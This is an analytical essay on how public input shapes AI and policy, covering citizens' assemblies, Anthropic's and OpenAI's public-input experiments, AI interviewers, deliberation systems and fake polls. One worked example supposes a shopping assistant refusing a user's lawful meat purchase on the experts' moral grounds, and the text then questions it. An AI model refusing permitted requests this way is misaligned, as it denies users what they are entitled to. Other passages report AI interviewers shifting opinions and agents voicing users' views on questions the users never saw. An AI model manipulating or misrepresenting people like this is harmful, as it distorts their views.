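Changes like these make it hard to say how much of an assembly's work a government has adopted. A law that bans a few flights could be counted as acting on a proposal, even though it doesn't do what members asked. Macron said in June 2020 that he had accepted 98% of the proposals, but when the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

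Some filtering was reasonable. Ministers and legislators answer to voters, while the convention's members didn't, and 150 people can't foresee every legal or financial problem in 149 proposals. Macron's mistake was to promise no filter. Members had given up many weekends on that understanding, so each later change looked like a betrayal, even where the government had a decent argument for it.

Ireland used a more successful arrangement for its assembly on abortion. Parliament set up the assembly in 2016, a parliamentary committee then examined its recommendations, and voters made the final decision on the constitutional question in a 2018 referendum. The assembly's proposals were filtered there too, but everyone could see who filtered them.

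Snohomish County promised much less than Macron did, but the council could still avoid some of the French confusion by publishing whether it will adopt, change or reject each of the 35 recommendations, and why. Residents could then see what happened to the oversight board and which official or vote decided it.

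## How AI companies turn public input into model behaviour

A county council can adopt an assembly's recommendation by voting for it, but an AI company that accepts a rule still has to get its model to follow it. Staff have to turn what people said into something they can train a model on, train the model, and then check whether its behaviour has changed. Meta's forums ended with people's ratings of proposals, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used public input to train a model.

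### A constitution from public votes

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for how a model should behave. Its staff compiled the 2023 version themselves from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe replacing it with principles from the public for one experimental model.

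The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools didn't let them balance for race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% hadn't, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

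Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people write short statements and vote on each other's. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Staff wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. They didn't discuss anything with each other, so the exercise was closer to a poll in which respondents write the questions than to a citizens' assembly.

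Letting people write the questions partly answers Bourdieu's complaint that sponsors choose them. But staff still decided which statements to keep, and only 275 remained after they removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant statements. They counted a statement as irrelevant if a constitution couldn't make it happen, such as "The AI should report illegal activity," since the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair reason in 2023, but AI agents can now send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a real question.

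### How Polis scores a statement

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then gives each statement a score:

**score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)**

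Each fraction is roughly the share of a group's voters who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull it towards one-half when few people have voted, so three early supporters can't give a statement a perfect score. Multiplying the fractions means that weak support in any group drags down the whole result. Here is how two statements would do in two groups of 100 if everyone voted:

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Overall | Score |
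|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 100 | 40 | 70% | 101/102 × 41/102 = 0.40 |
| Statement B | 65 | 65 | 65% | 66/102 × 66/102 = 0.42 |

Statement B wins, even though 70 people don't support it and only 60 don't support Statement A. The formula treats overriding most of one group as worse than disappointing somewhat more people spread across both groups. This view is defensible, and many constitutions protect minorities for similar reasons, but it is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the votes.

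The protection also depends on how Polis draws the groups. Suppose 20 of the 200 people object to a statement that everyone else supports. If Polis puts ten of them in each of two groups, the statement scores 0.80, high enough to have entered the constitution in this experiment. If it puts all 20 in a group of their own, the score falls to about 0.05. A small minority therefore has very little protection unless its members vote alike on enough other statements to form a group, in which case it has something close to a veto.

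Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that choosing statements by agreement across groups can obscure real conflicts and exclude minority views. They found that none of the selection rules they compared was best on every democratic criterion. A rule that aims at proportional representation, for instance, would give a tenth of the participants a claim to roughly a tenth of the places among the selected statements, even for views that most others reject. Such a rule would suit a report on what people think better than a constitution, because the model would then have to follow principles that contradict each other.

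### From statements to a trained model

The votes ranked the statements but didn't determine how many to use. Staff counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they used the 95 highest-ranked public statements. They hadn't changed their training methods and thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to work. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, equivalent to 85% agreement in both groups.

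Chance probably affected which statements were selected. If votes were spread evenly, about 140 people would have voted on each of the 275 statements, perhaps 50 of them in the smaller group. At 85% agreement, 50 votes have a margin of error of about 10 points, so another sample of Americans could easily have put some statements on the other side of the cutoff.

Three people then merged overlapping statements, and staff reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They used this form because, in constitutional training, a model writes two answers to a prompt and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Many such choices train a scoring model, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well.

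All the principles had equal weight in this process, although some had far more support than others. The constitution also affected only the part of training meant to make the model harmless, which used a set of harmful prompts that staff hadn't adapted to the public's principles. To make the model helpful, Anthropic used the same human ratings as for its other models. So the public's principle that answers should be easy to understand mostly influenced how the model dealt with harmful requests.

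Huang and colleagues also didn't ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, and left that to the model. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. The comparison suggests that whoever interprets a constitution has much of the power, and here the model interpreted it rather than the participants or the staff.

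### What the tests found

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution had more on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

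The two models did equally well on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principles. The lower bias is the most encouraging result, but only one model was trained on each constitution, and repeating the training might have given a somewhat different gap.

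Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

The public's model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions. When it answered questions from opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often refused to give an opinion. If so, the result is consistent with participants' request for impartiality, since people can hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to repeat them.

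None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles. Some examples suggest that it did. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, for example, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. The human raters also came from a separate crowdwork platform, so their ratings don't show whether the people who wrote and voted on the statements would have been happy with the result.

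Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have given more useful answers if staff had shown them examples of model behaviour. People can agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about what a respectful answer to a particular question would be. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose building constitutions from the reasons and values people express. OpenAI has asked people to judge specific answers.

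### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 exercise

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a programme of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic input to AI. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial that one grant paid for, with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. The trial used divisive cases, such as a user asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. The organisers looked for the values that participants considered wisest in each situation and combined them into what they called a moral graph.

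*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, which is impressive for a subject like abortion. But the project covered only collecting and reconciling values and stopped before training a model, so the figure describes how people felt about the process, not about a chatbot's answers.

OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and "encode" it into its products, the news site OODA Loop reported. The team's 2025 exercise compared people's rankings of chatbot answers with the Model Spec. Roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. Because OpenAI chose the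 prompts, participants couldn't raise a subject that the company had left out. Participants in the 2023 experiment had more freedom to raise their own subjects.

People mostly agreed with the Spec on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec, and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, which a model then checked against participants' explanations. The researcher caught things the automated version missed, such as participants' wish for a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the second method would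 be hard to use with many more people.

Two summaries of OpenAI's announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
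| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change altered very little. According to OwnYourAI, the old text already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new text kept that condition and made clear that the subject didn't matter. Many participants supported the two proposals that would have let the model do something new, but both failed, at least for now.

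OpenAI may well have been right about both, since participants judged single conversations without weighing the wider risks. But if a company accepts clarifications and rejects substantive changes, the public has influence mainly where it already agrees with the company. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

The exercise may turn out to be more useful for checking models. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the prompts. The same participants rated these criteria from −10 to 10 and wrote some of them. Outsiders can use the criteria to score any company's model.

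The criteria come in a full version and a shorter one that keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion against unrequested religious commentary and another in favour of explaining the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

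The criteria were tested with 982 people, some of them new to the study. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they are a reasonable guide to this group's average preferences but a poor guide to any one person's.

### What reached the current documents

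When OpenAI released the February 2025 Model Spec, it said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI was investing in.

The link to the October 2026 version is much weaker. It organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This reason would have applied whatever participants had said in 2025. Several of the five values, such as honesty, match things participants favoured, but the Spec already contained principles on honesty before anyone asked them.

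Some of the 2025 wording may have survived, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old. But a small clarification about political content falls far short of the public choosing the values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. Under this arrangement, people have a say over their own conversations but do not decide as a public on rules for everyone.

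When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from its public input experiment. The other principles from the experiment stayed in an experimental model. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. It described getting feedback on this document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not describe a public vote. Any influence of the 2023 participants on the current text is therefore likely to be slight and indirect.

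CIP has since moved from one company's model to a recurring international survey, Global Dialogues, which was the source of its sample of 1,103 people in 69 countries. Participants use a platform called Remesh to write answers in their own words and vote on a few of other people's answers. Software then estimates how each person would have voted on the rest, as Hafid and colleagues explain, so part of the recorded agreement is a prediction.

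CIP publishes the data for researchers, AI developers and governments to use. This makes the survey less dependent on any one company, but also means no company has to respond to the results. A developer could consult them without telling anyone, or quote a favourable percentage without changing its model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the survey had influenced the model.

### Are these methods democratic?

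The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current proposals for aligning AI democratically all rely on procedures that aren't democratic. They discuss crowdsourcing, which trains a model on many people's moral judgements; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's judgements of its answers; and constitutional training, which uses a written list of principles.

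One could reasonably object that a worker paid to compare two chatbot answers doesn't represent anyone, and that a company that writes its model's constitution itself hasn't asked the public. Collecting many judgements doesn't change this if the company decides whose judgements to collect and how to use them.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that the objection confuses deciding which rules an AI should follow with getting the AI to follow them. The three techniques deal with the second problem, and each can be used with rules chosen by experts or the public. Philosophers could write a constitution, or everyone affected could vote on one. Similarly, experts or the public could supply the judgements for the other two methods.

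The 2023 experiment strongly supports this reply, because Anthropic used the same training with two constitutions, one written by its staff and one based largely on public votes. Constitutional training can't be undemocratic in itself if it works the same way with both.

But showing that a technique *can* carry democratic input doesn't show that any company has used it democratically. Steingrüber and Baum accept this and warn that some approaches may be democratic in name only. They explain that because people disagree about values and nobody can prove which ones are correct, a company can't justify its rules by showing that they are true. Advocates of democratic alignment hope to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say in them. By that standard, 1,002 Americans can't authorise rules for users in other countries, and 1,000 people can't authorise rules if the company is free to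 decline their proposals.

The two problems are also harder to separate in practice than the reply suggests. In 2023, staff discarded statements that constitutional training couldn't implement, limited the rest to 95 ideas for technical reasons, and reworded them to fit a template. The technique therefore affected which public wishes could become rules. So Schuster and Kilov are wrong if they mean that these techniques can never serve a democratic decision, but they have a point about how companies have used them.

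Steingrüber and Baum suggest that combining public and expert input may work better than using either alone. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was somewhat similar, except that OpenAI held the veto over input about its own product.

Even a fair vote on a constitution would cover only a small part of what determines how a model behaves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in development where the public could have a say, including the choice of training data, the model's design and its training goals. A small number of people still make most of these decisions. The list begins with whether to build the system at all, a question that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put to its participants.

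## AI systems that interview, summarise or stand in for the public

OpenAI and Anthropic let people answer for themselves and used software mainly afterwards, as Canada did when it used language models to sort its consultation replies. AI systems can also take part earlier. They can interview people, who still give their own answers, or turn what a group wrote into one statement for everybody. An AI agent can even answer in someone's place, perhaps without that person knowing the question. As AI does more of this work, an organiser can include more people, but less of the result comes from what they said.

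### AI that asks the questions

Anthropic and Second Raven have both used AI interviewers in their research. A chatbot that responds to each answer can draw out more than a fixed questionnaire, but it may also change people's opinions while recording them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes in 1,173 Americans.

Participants read a neutral summary of one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated the policy. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it by text in a group of three, and gave a final rating.

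The chatbot improved the discussions. About 62% of the groups that had used it scored above the median control group for discussion quality, and the gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same language model powered the chatbot and graded the discussions, which could favour groups that had picked up the chatbot's style, but a second model and a human check of 108 messages broadly supported the grades.

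| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change over the whole session, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

By the end, opinions had moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot led people to change their minds sooner but didn't systematically steer them. That is a fair reading for this chatbot and these three policies.

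This result is less reassuring for surveys, because most AI interviews are not followed by a group discussion. A pollster who recorded opinions straight after the chat would have found that about one participant in seven had switched position, roughly twice the share in the control group. A sponsor could also give the AI less neutral instructions, and outsiders would need both the instructions and the transcripts to notice.

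### AI that drafts a shared statement

In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from people exchanging reasons. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. The system used Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, which the researchers had trained further for the task.

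The groups had about five members each. Revel and Pénigaud describe the procedure:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question.
2. The language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, given what that member had written. It had learned to do this from people's rankings of other statements.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and picked the top four drafts.
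5. The members ranked those four themselves, and the same rule chose a winner.
6. The members wrote critiques of the winner, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised statement.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time. A draft wins if most members prefer it to each of the others. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the method picks a winner by giving precedence to the stronger majorities.

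The members made the final choice, but only among four drafts that the software predicted they would like. If the second model underrated a draft they would have preferred, they never saw it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the DeepMind researchers explain that they care more about saving time and reaching more people than about beating human mediators. The follow-up also reports that groups ended up less divided than they began, and that the revised statements won more approval than the first ones.

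The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. This may be a sensible way to reach agreement. But anyone who read a revised statement as a measurement of opinion would overestimate how many people held the minority view.

Later critics have objected to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a system named after him that searches for the most agreeable statement may conflict with his theory. Revel and Pénigaud add that the members never had to answer one another. They wrote to a machine instead of defending their views to people who rejected them.

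One remedy is to produce several statements that represent the group proportionally. Revel and Pénigaud describe one such method, Generative Social Choice. If five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who agree with one another are entitled to one of the five. The set can then show a disagreement that a single statement would have to obscure.

Participants in that research liked statements that a language model wrote in one step about as much as those from the full procedure, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether a summary represents everyone fairly. Revel and Pénigaud say it is still unclear how quality holds up with thousands of people. The experiment included 100, and the language model could handle at most 20 at a time.

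### Agents that argue on a person's behalf

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and rank. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI agents that do most of this for them, in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent briefly interviewed a person about a topic in AI safety, then represented them in a discussion with four other agents about how to divide a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. A separate model wrote the final budget.

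The study had 746 American participants, and each tried three processes on different topics. They rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion with four agents themselves | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to the discussion | 6.9 |
| Giving an interview to one AI model, which decided alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and in-person participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% evidently comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model and in-person participation scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives about 58% for participants' direct comparison of the three processes, and 40% for the ratings they gave during the processes. Agents came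 second on every measure, but the share of the gap they closed varied by measure.

The evidence that agents matched the people they represented comes from the participants themselves, who generally agreed that their agent had been accurate and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said, though one complained that the agent had been "steamrolled." The other four agents in each discussion represented invented people, so the study can't show whether five real people would all have accepted the outcome.

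Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which every agent represented an invented person, to find out what gives an agent influence. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted:

**similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences, in percentage points**

If someone wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 and got 25–25–25–25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

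People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferred numbers. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents based on Mistral Large had less influence than the rest. Two people with identical views could therefore have unequal influence because of their instructions or choice of model. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would exploit this.

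Limiting how often an agent may speak could help, but nobody has tested this in the system, and it wouldn't fix the agents' tendency to agree. In an earlier round of 1,000 discussions, the agents drafted policies in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers introduced the budget partly to force a conflict. People who disagree about AI rarely settle so quickly, so an organiser who sees such quick agreement should doubt that the agents pressed their users' views.

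### Agents that answer without asking

Habermolt, a public website, takes delegation further. Its agents interview users and store what they learn as a written profile. Each agent periodically looks through the open discussions and joins any for which it judges that the profile has enough information. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate statements. The Schulze method then picks a winner from the rankings. The user may not know that the discussion exists. If a user sends their agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews them on the topic.

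Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), the developers of *HABERMOLT*, measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from profiles alone scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is." Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

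The similar opinions could still be accurate, since people who sign up for such a site may think alike, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. But two-thirds of the users are very unlikely to have had the same opening phrase in mind. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model fills gaps in the profile with its default view.

If so, the agents produce something like Converse's non-attitudes. People's careless answers sometimes cancel out, but agents that share a default would all lean the same way, so adding more of them would make the error look like a strong majority.

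Users are supposed to correct their agent's mistakes by editing what it wrote, and a weekly email shows them one recent action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, though they may have been content. If a user corrects their profile, this changes what the agent will write in future, but its past opinions are still counted.

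Better profiles might help. Revel and Pénigaud cite a 2024 study in which AI models given the transcript of a multi-hour interview with a person predicted that person's behaviour with a reported accuracy of 85%. Few people will sit through an interview that long for every subject, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give anyone the chance to reconsider after hearing the other side.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing a final statement and found that the statements agents accepted most readily tended to be vague. On a five-point scale of how directly a policymaker could use the statement, the site's usual method scored 2.2 from one AI judge and 1.5 from another. Telling a model to "be specific" raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. Whether agents would accept the specific version is unclear, because the comparison covered only ten discussions and the judges disagreed widely.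 One rated the specific version as representing the agents better than a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

### Who stays away when AI is involved

An organiser might hope that AI will draw more people in by saving them time, but it could also put some off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks for running a discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, randomly arranged, three of tasks a human would do and three of tasks AI would do. After each one, they said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

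Ratings of interest and quality were both about 0.3 points lower when AI did the task, a small difference equal to 15% of a standard deviation for interest and 22% for quality. People were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions or organised arguments, which is much of what the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

The participants in DeepMind's experiment had used the system, while the Germans had only read about one, so experience may make people more favourable. But most people deciding whether to accept an invitation have never used such a system, so the German result is the better guide to who will turn up.

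The penalty was larger among people who saw serious risks or few benefits in AI, and it largely disappeared among people with the opposite views. This might do little harm to an AI-run discussion of local parks, but in a discussion of AI policy, people with the strongest doubts about AI would be the most likely to stay away. The organiser would have to balance the group on attitudes to AI, as with citizens' assemblies, or offer a human-run version.

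### Fake respondents

The agents in these studies are identified as agents, but online pollsters also have to deal with AI-written answers passed off as human. Meneses, in *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, describes the withdrawal of a widely publicised 2024 survey that had claimed a rise in church attendance in Britain. The withdrawal exposed the damage that bogus respondents, AI-assisted fraud and "survey farms" (organised operations that fill in questionnaires) can do to online research.

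Bogus survey answers predate chatbots. In a 2022 experiment with an opt-in panel, the Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, help pollsters catch some respondents who click without reading, but a language model can follow the instruction.

A small number of fakes can change a close result. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits 510 to 490, 21 fake respondents on the losing side would reverse the majority. That is about 2% of the enlarged sample. In a poll of the same size, reversing a 64–36 majority, like the one AP-NORC found on the pace of AI, would take 281. Fraudsters who only want to be paid for completing surveys have no reason to coordinate their answers, so they would more often obscure a result than reverse it. Their answers can still badly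 distort estimates for small groups or rare behaviour, as in the case of the submarine captains.

A probability sample offers better protection because the pollster chooses whom to invite, so a fraudster can't sign up repeatedly. But an invited person can still have a chatbot fill in the form.

### Wedgewood Polls

Someone who wants to fake public opinion can also make up poll results without interviewing anyone. On 20 October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented almost all of its data on that year's American elections. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports that the *New York Times* and Silver Bulletin, two of the best-known sites that collect and average polls, had carried its figures. Wedgewood called the scheme an "experimental project" to see how easily a made-up pollster could gain attention, and said that one poll, in Nebraska, was real.

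The sites had made some checks, and in August they excluded an earlier fake pollster, Median Strategies. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) recounts that the mayor of Los Angeles had cited Median's invented poll as a sign of momentum. According to PBS News, the *Times* and another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, left Median out because it hadn't disclosed basic facts such as who ran it.

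Wedgewood did answer such questions. According to Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, it gave them a description of its methods and two names, one of which belonged to someone with confirmed experience in polling. On 15 October it sent them raw data, which was also fake. Their investigation led to the admission five days later. Disclosure therefore kept out a fraudulent pollster that made little effort, but catching one that made more effort required somebody to examine the individual responses.

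Wedgewood may not have needed AI, since anyone with a spreadsheet can invent percentages. But AI makes it easier to produce convincing raw data, and chatbots also helped spread the results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) collected seven AI and search services' answers to voters' questions and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll. These were under 1% of the answers collected, but they covered 15 of the 63 races in the study. Most cited an aggregator's table. Copilot gave 298 of them and Gemini only 13, so the services could evidently have quoted the polls less often.

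Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan politician who dropped out of a Democratic primary, said her fundraising dried up after a Wedgewood poll put her support in single digits. The poll plainly hurt her campaign, though it may have had other troubles too.

A made-up poll on AI regulation would never be checked against an election result, and if it put support at 66%, it would match genuine polls and attract little suspicion. After Median's confession, AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, said that legitimate polls "are based on responses from the public." By that standard, the opinions that Habermolt's agents write on questions their users never saw aren't a poll either, no matter how honestly the site labels them.

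### A mirror that shouldn't bind

Revel and Pénigaud wouldn't let an AI system's output decide anything, even if the fraud and technical faults went away and the system could faithfully summarise what millions of people had told it. They start from the claim that no collective will exists apart from the procedure that produces it, and illustrate this with an example of seven people who rank three options.

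| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four of the seven votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, B wins by 9 points to 8. The Schulze method also picks A, because four of the seven people prefer it to each of the others. All three counts use the same opinions, and no further fact about the seven people shows which rule is correct.

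An AI summary adds more choices of this kind, including what to look for and how much weight to give minorities. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that such a summary is one reasonable picture among several. Readers can still use it to reconsider their own views, since they may discover that opponents share some of their concerns or that a quarrel between parties hides broad agreement. Revel and Pénigaud compare the summary to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route.

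Elections also depend on a procedure, and people accept their results as binding. Revel and Pénigaud consider this objection and answer it by pointing to other differences between elections and AI systems. Voters can understand how a count works and see that each ballot counts once, but nobody can verify that a language model gave every contribution equal attention. Voters can also hold an elected official responsible, whereas a model can't meaningfully answer for its output. And if people came to believe that a system knew what they wanted better than they did, they would find it hard to object to its results, which people in a democracy must be able to do.

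These reasons are stronger than the claim about the collective will, which alone would also count against elections. They apply to some systems more than others. If a group ranks the drafts itself and the organiser publishes the rankings, anyone can repeat the count, which answers much of the first objection. But in Habermolt the agents do the ranking, and most users have never edited what their agents wrote.

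## How much the public's answer should decide

A legislature or company that knows what the public wants still has to decide how far to follow it. Revel and Pénigaud wouldn't let an AI summary of public opinion bind anyone, but the same question applies to polls, assemblies and elections. The answer depends partly on why public views deserve weight and on whether experts would decide better.

### The public or the experts

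Advocates of democratic AI want the public to choose, because people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts have ways to make decisions under moral uncertainty. One is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness." An expert lists the competing moral views, estimates how likely each is to be right, scores every option under each view, and picks the option with the highest weighted total.

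Suppose experts are deciding whether an AI shopping assistant should buy meat when a user asks for it. They think there is a 70% chance that eating meat is fine, in which case refusing would wrong the user slightly, and a 30% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong.

| | Meat is fine (70%) | Meat is seriously wrong (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy it | 0 | −10 | −3.0 |
| Refuse | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |

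Under this method, the assistant should refuse, although the experts think eating meat is probably fine. If they had scored the serious wrong at −2 instead of −10, buying would have come out slightly ahead, at −0.6. Nobody can check which score is right, so people who disagree about values will disagree about the scores too. The method may help experts be consistent, but a user who would have chosen other numbers has little reason to accept the result.

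Another reason to give the public a say is that AI systems restrict what people can do. An assistant that refuses to buy meat applies its maker's values to a user who may not share them. Steingrüber and Baum think the main worry is coercion, but whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to a shop, is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket. If everyone had to shop through the same assistant, its refusal would be much harder to defend.

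This reasoning supports giving the public more say in some AI decisions than in others. A job applicant can't choose which algorithm an employer uses, so applicants have a strong claim to influence the rules for it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone has a weaker claim. Governments could also protect people by making sure they can choose among several AI systems that behave differently, without holding a vote on any of them.

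A democratic procedure also needs its own justification, because some of the people affected may reasonably reject its rules. If everyone has to agree, the result may have too little content to regulate anything. Snohomish County's one unanimous recommendation, to use AI only where it is the best solution, gives officials little guidance.

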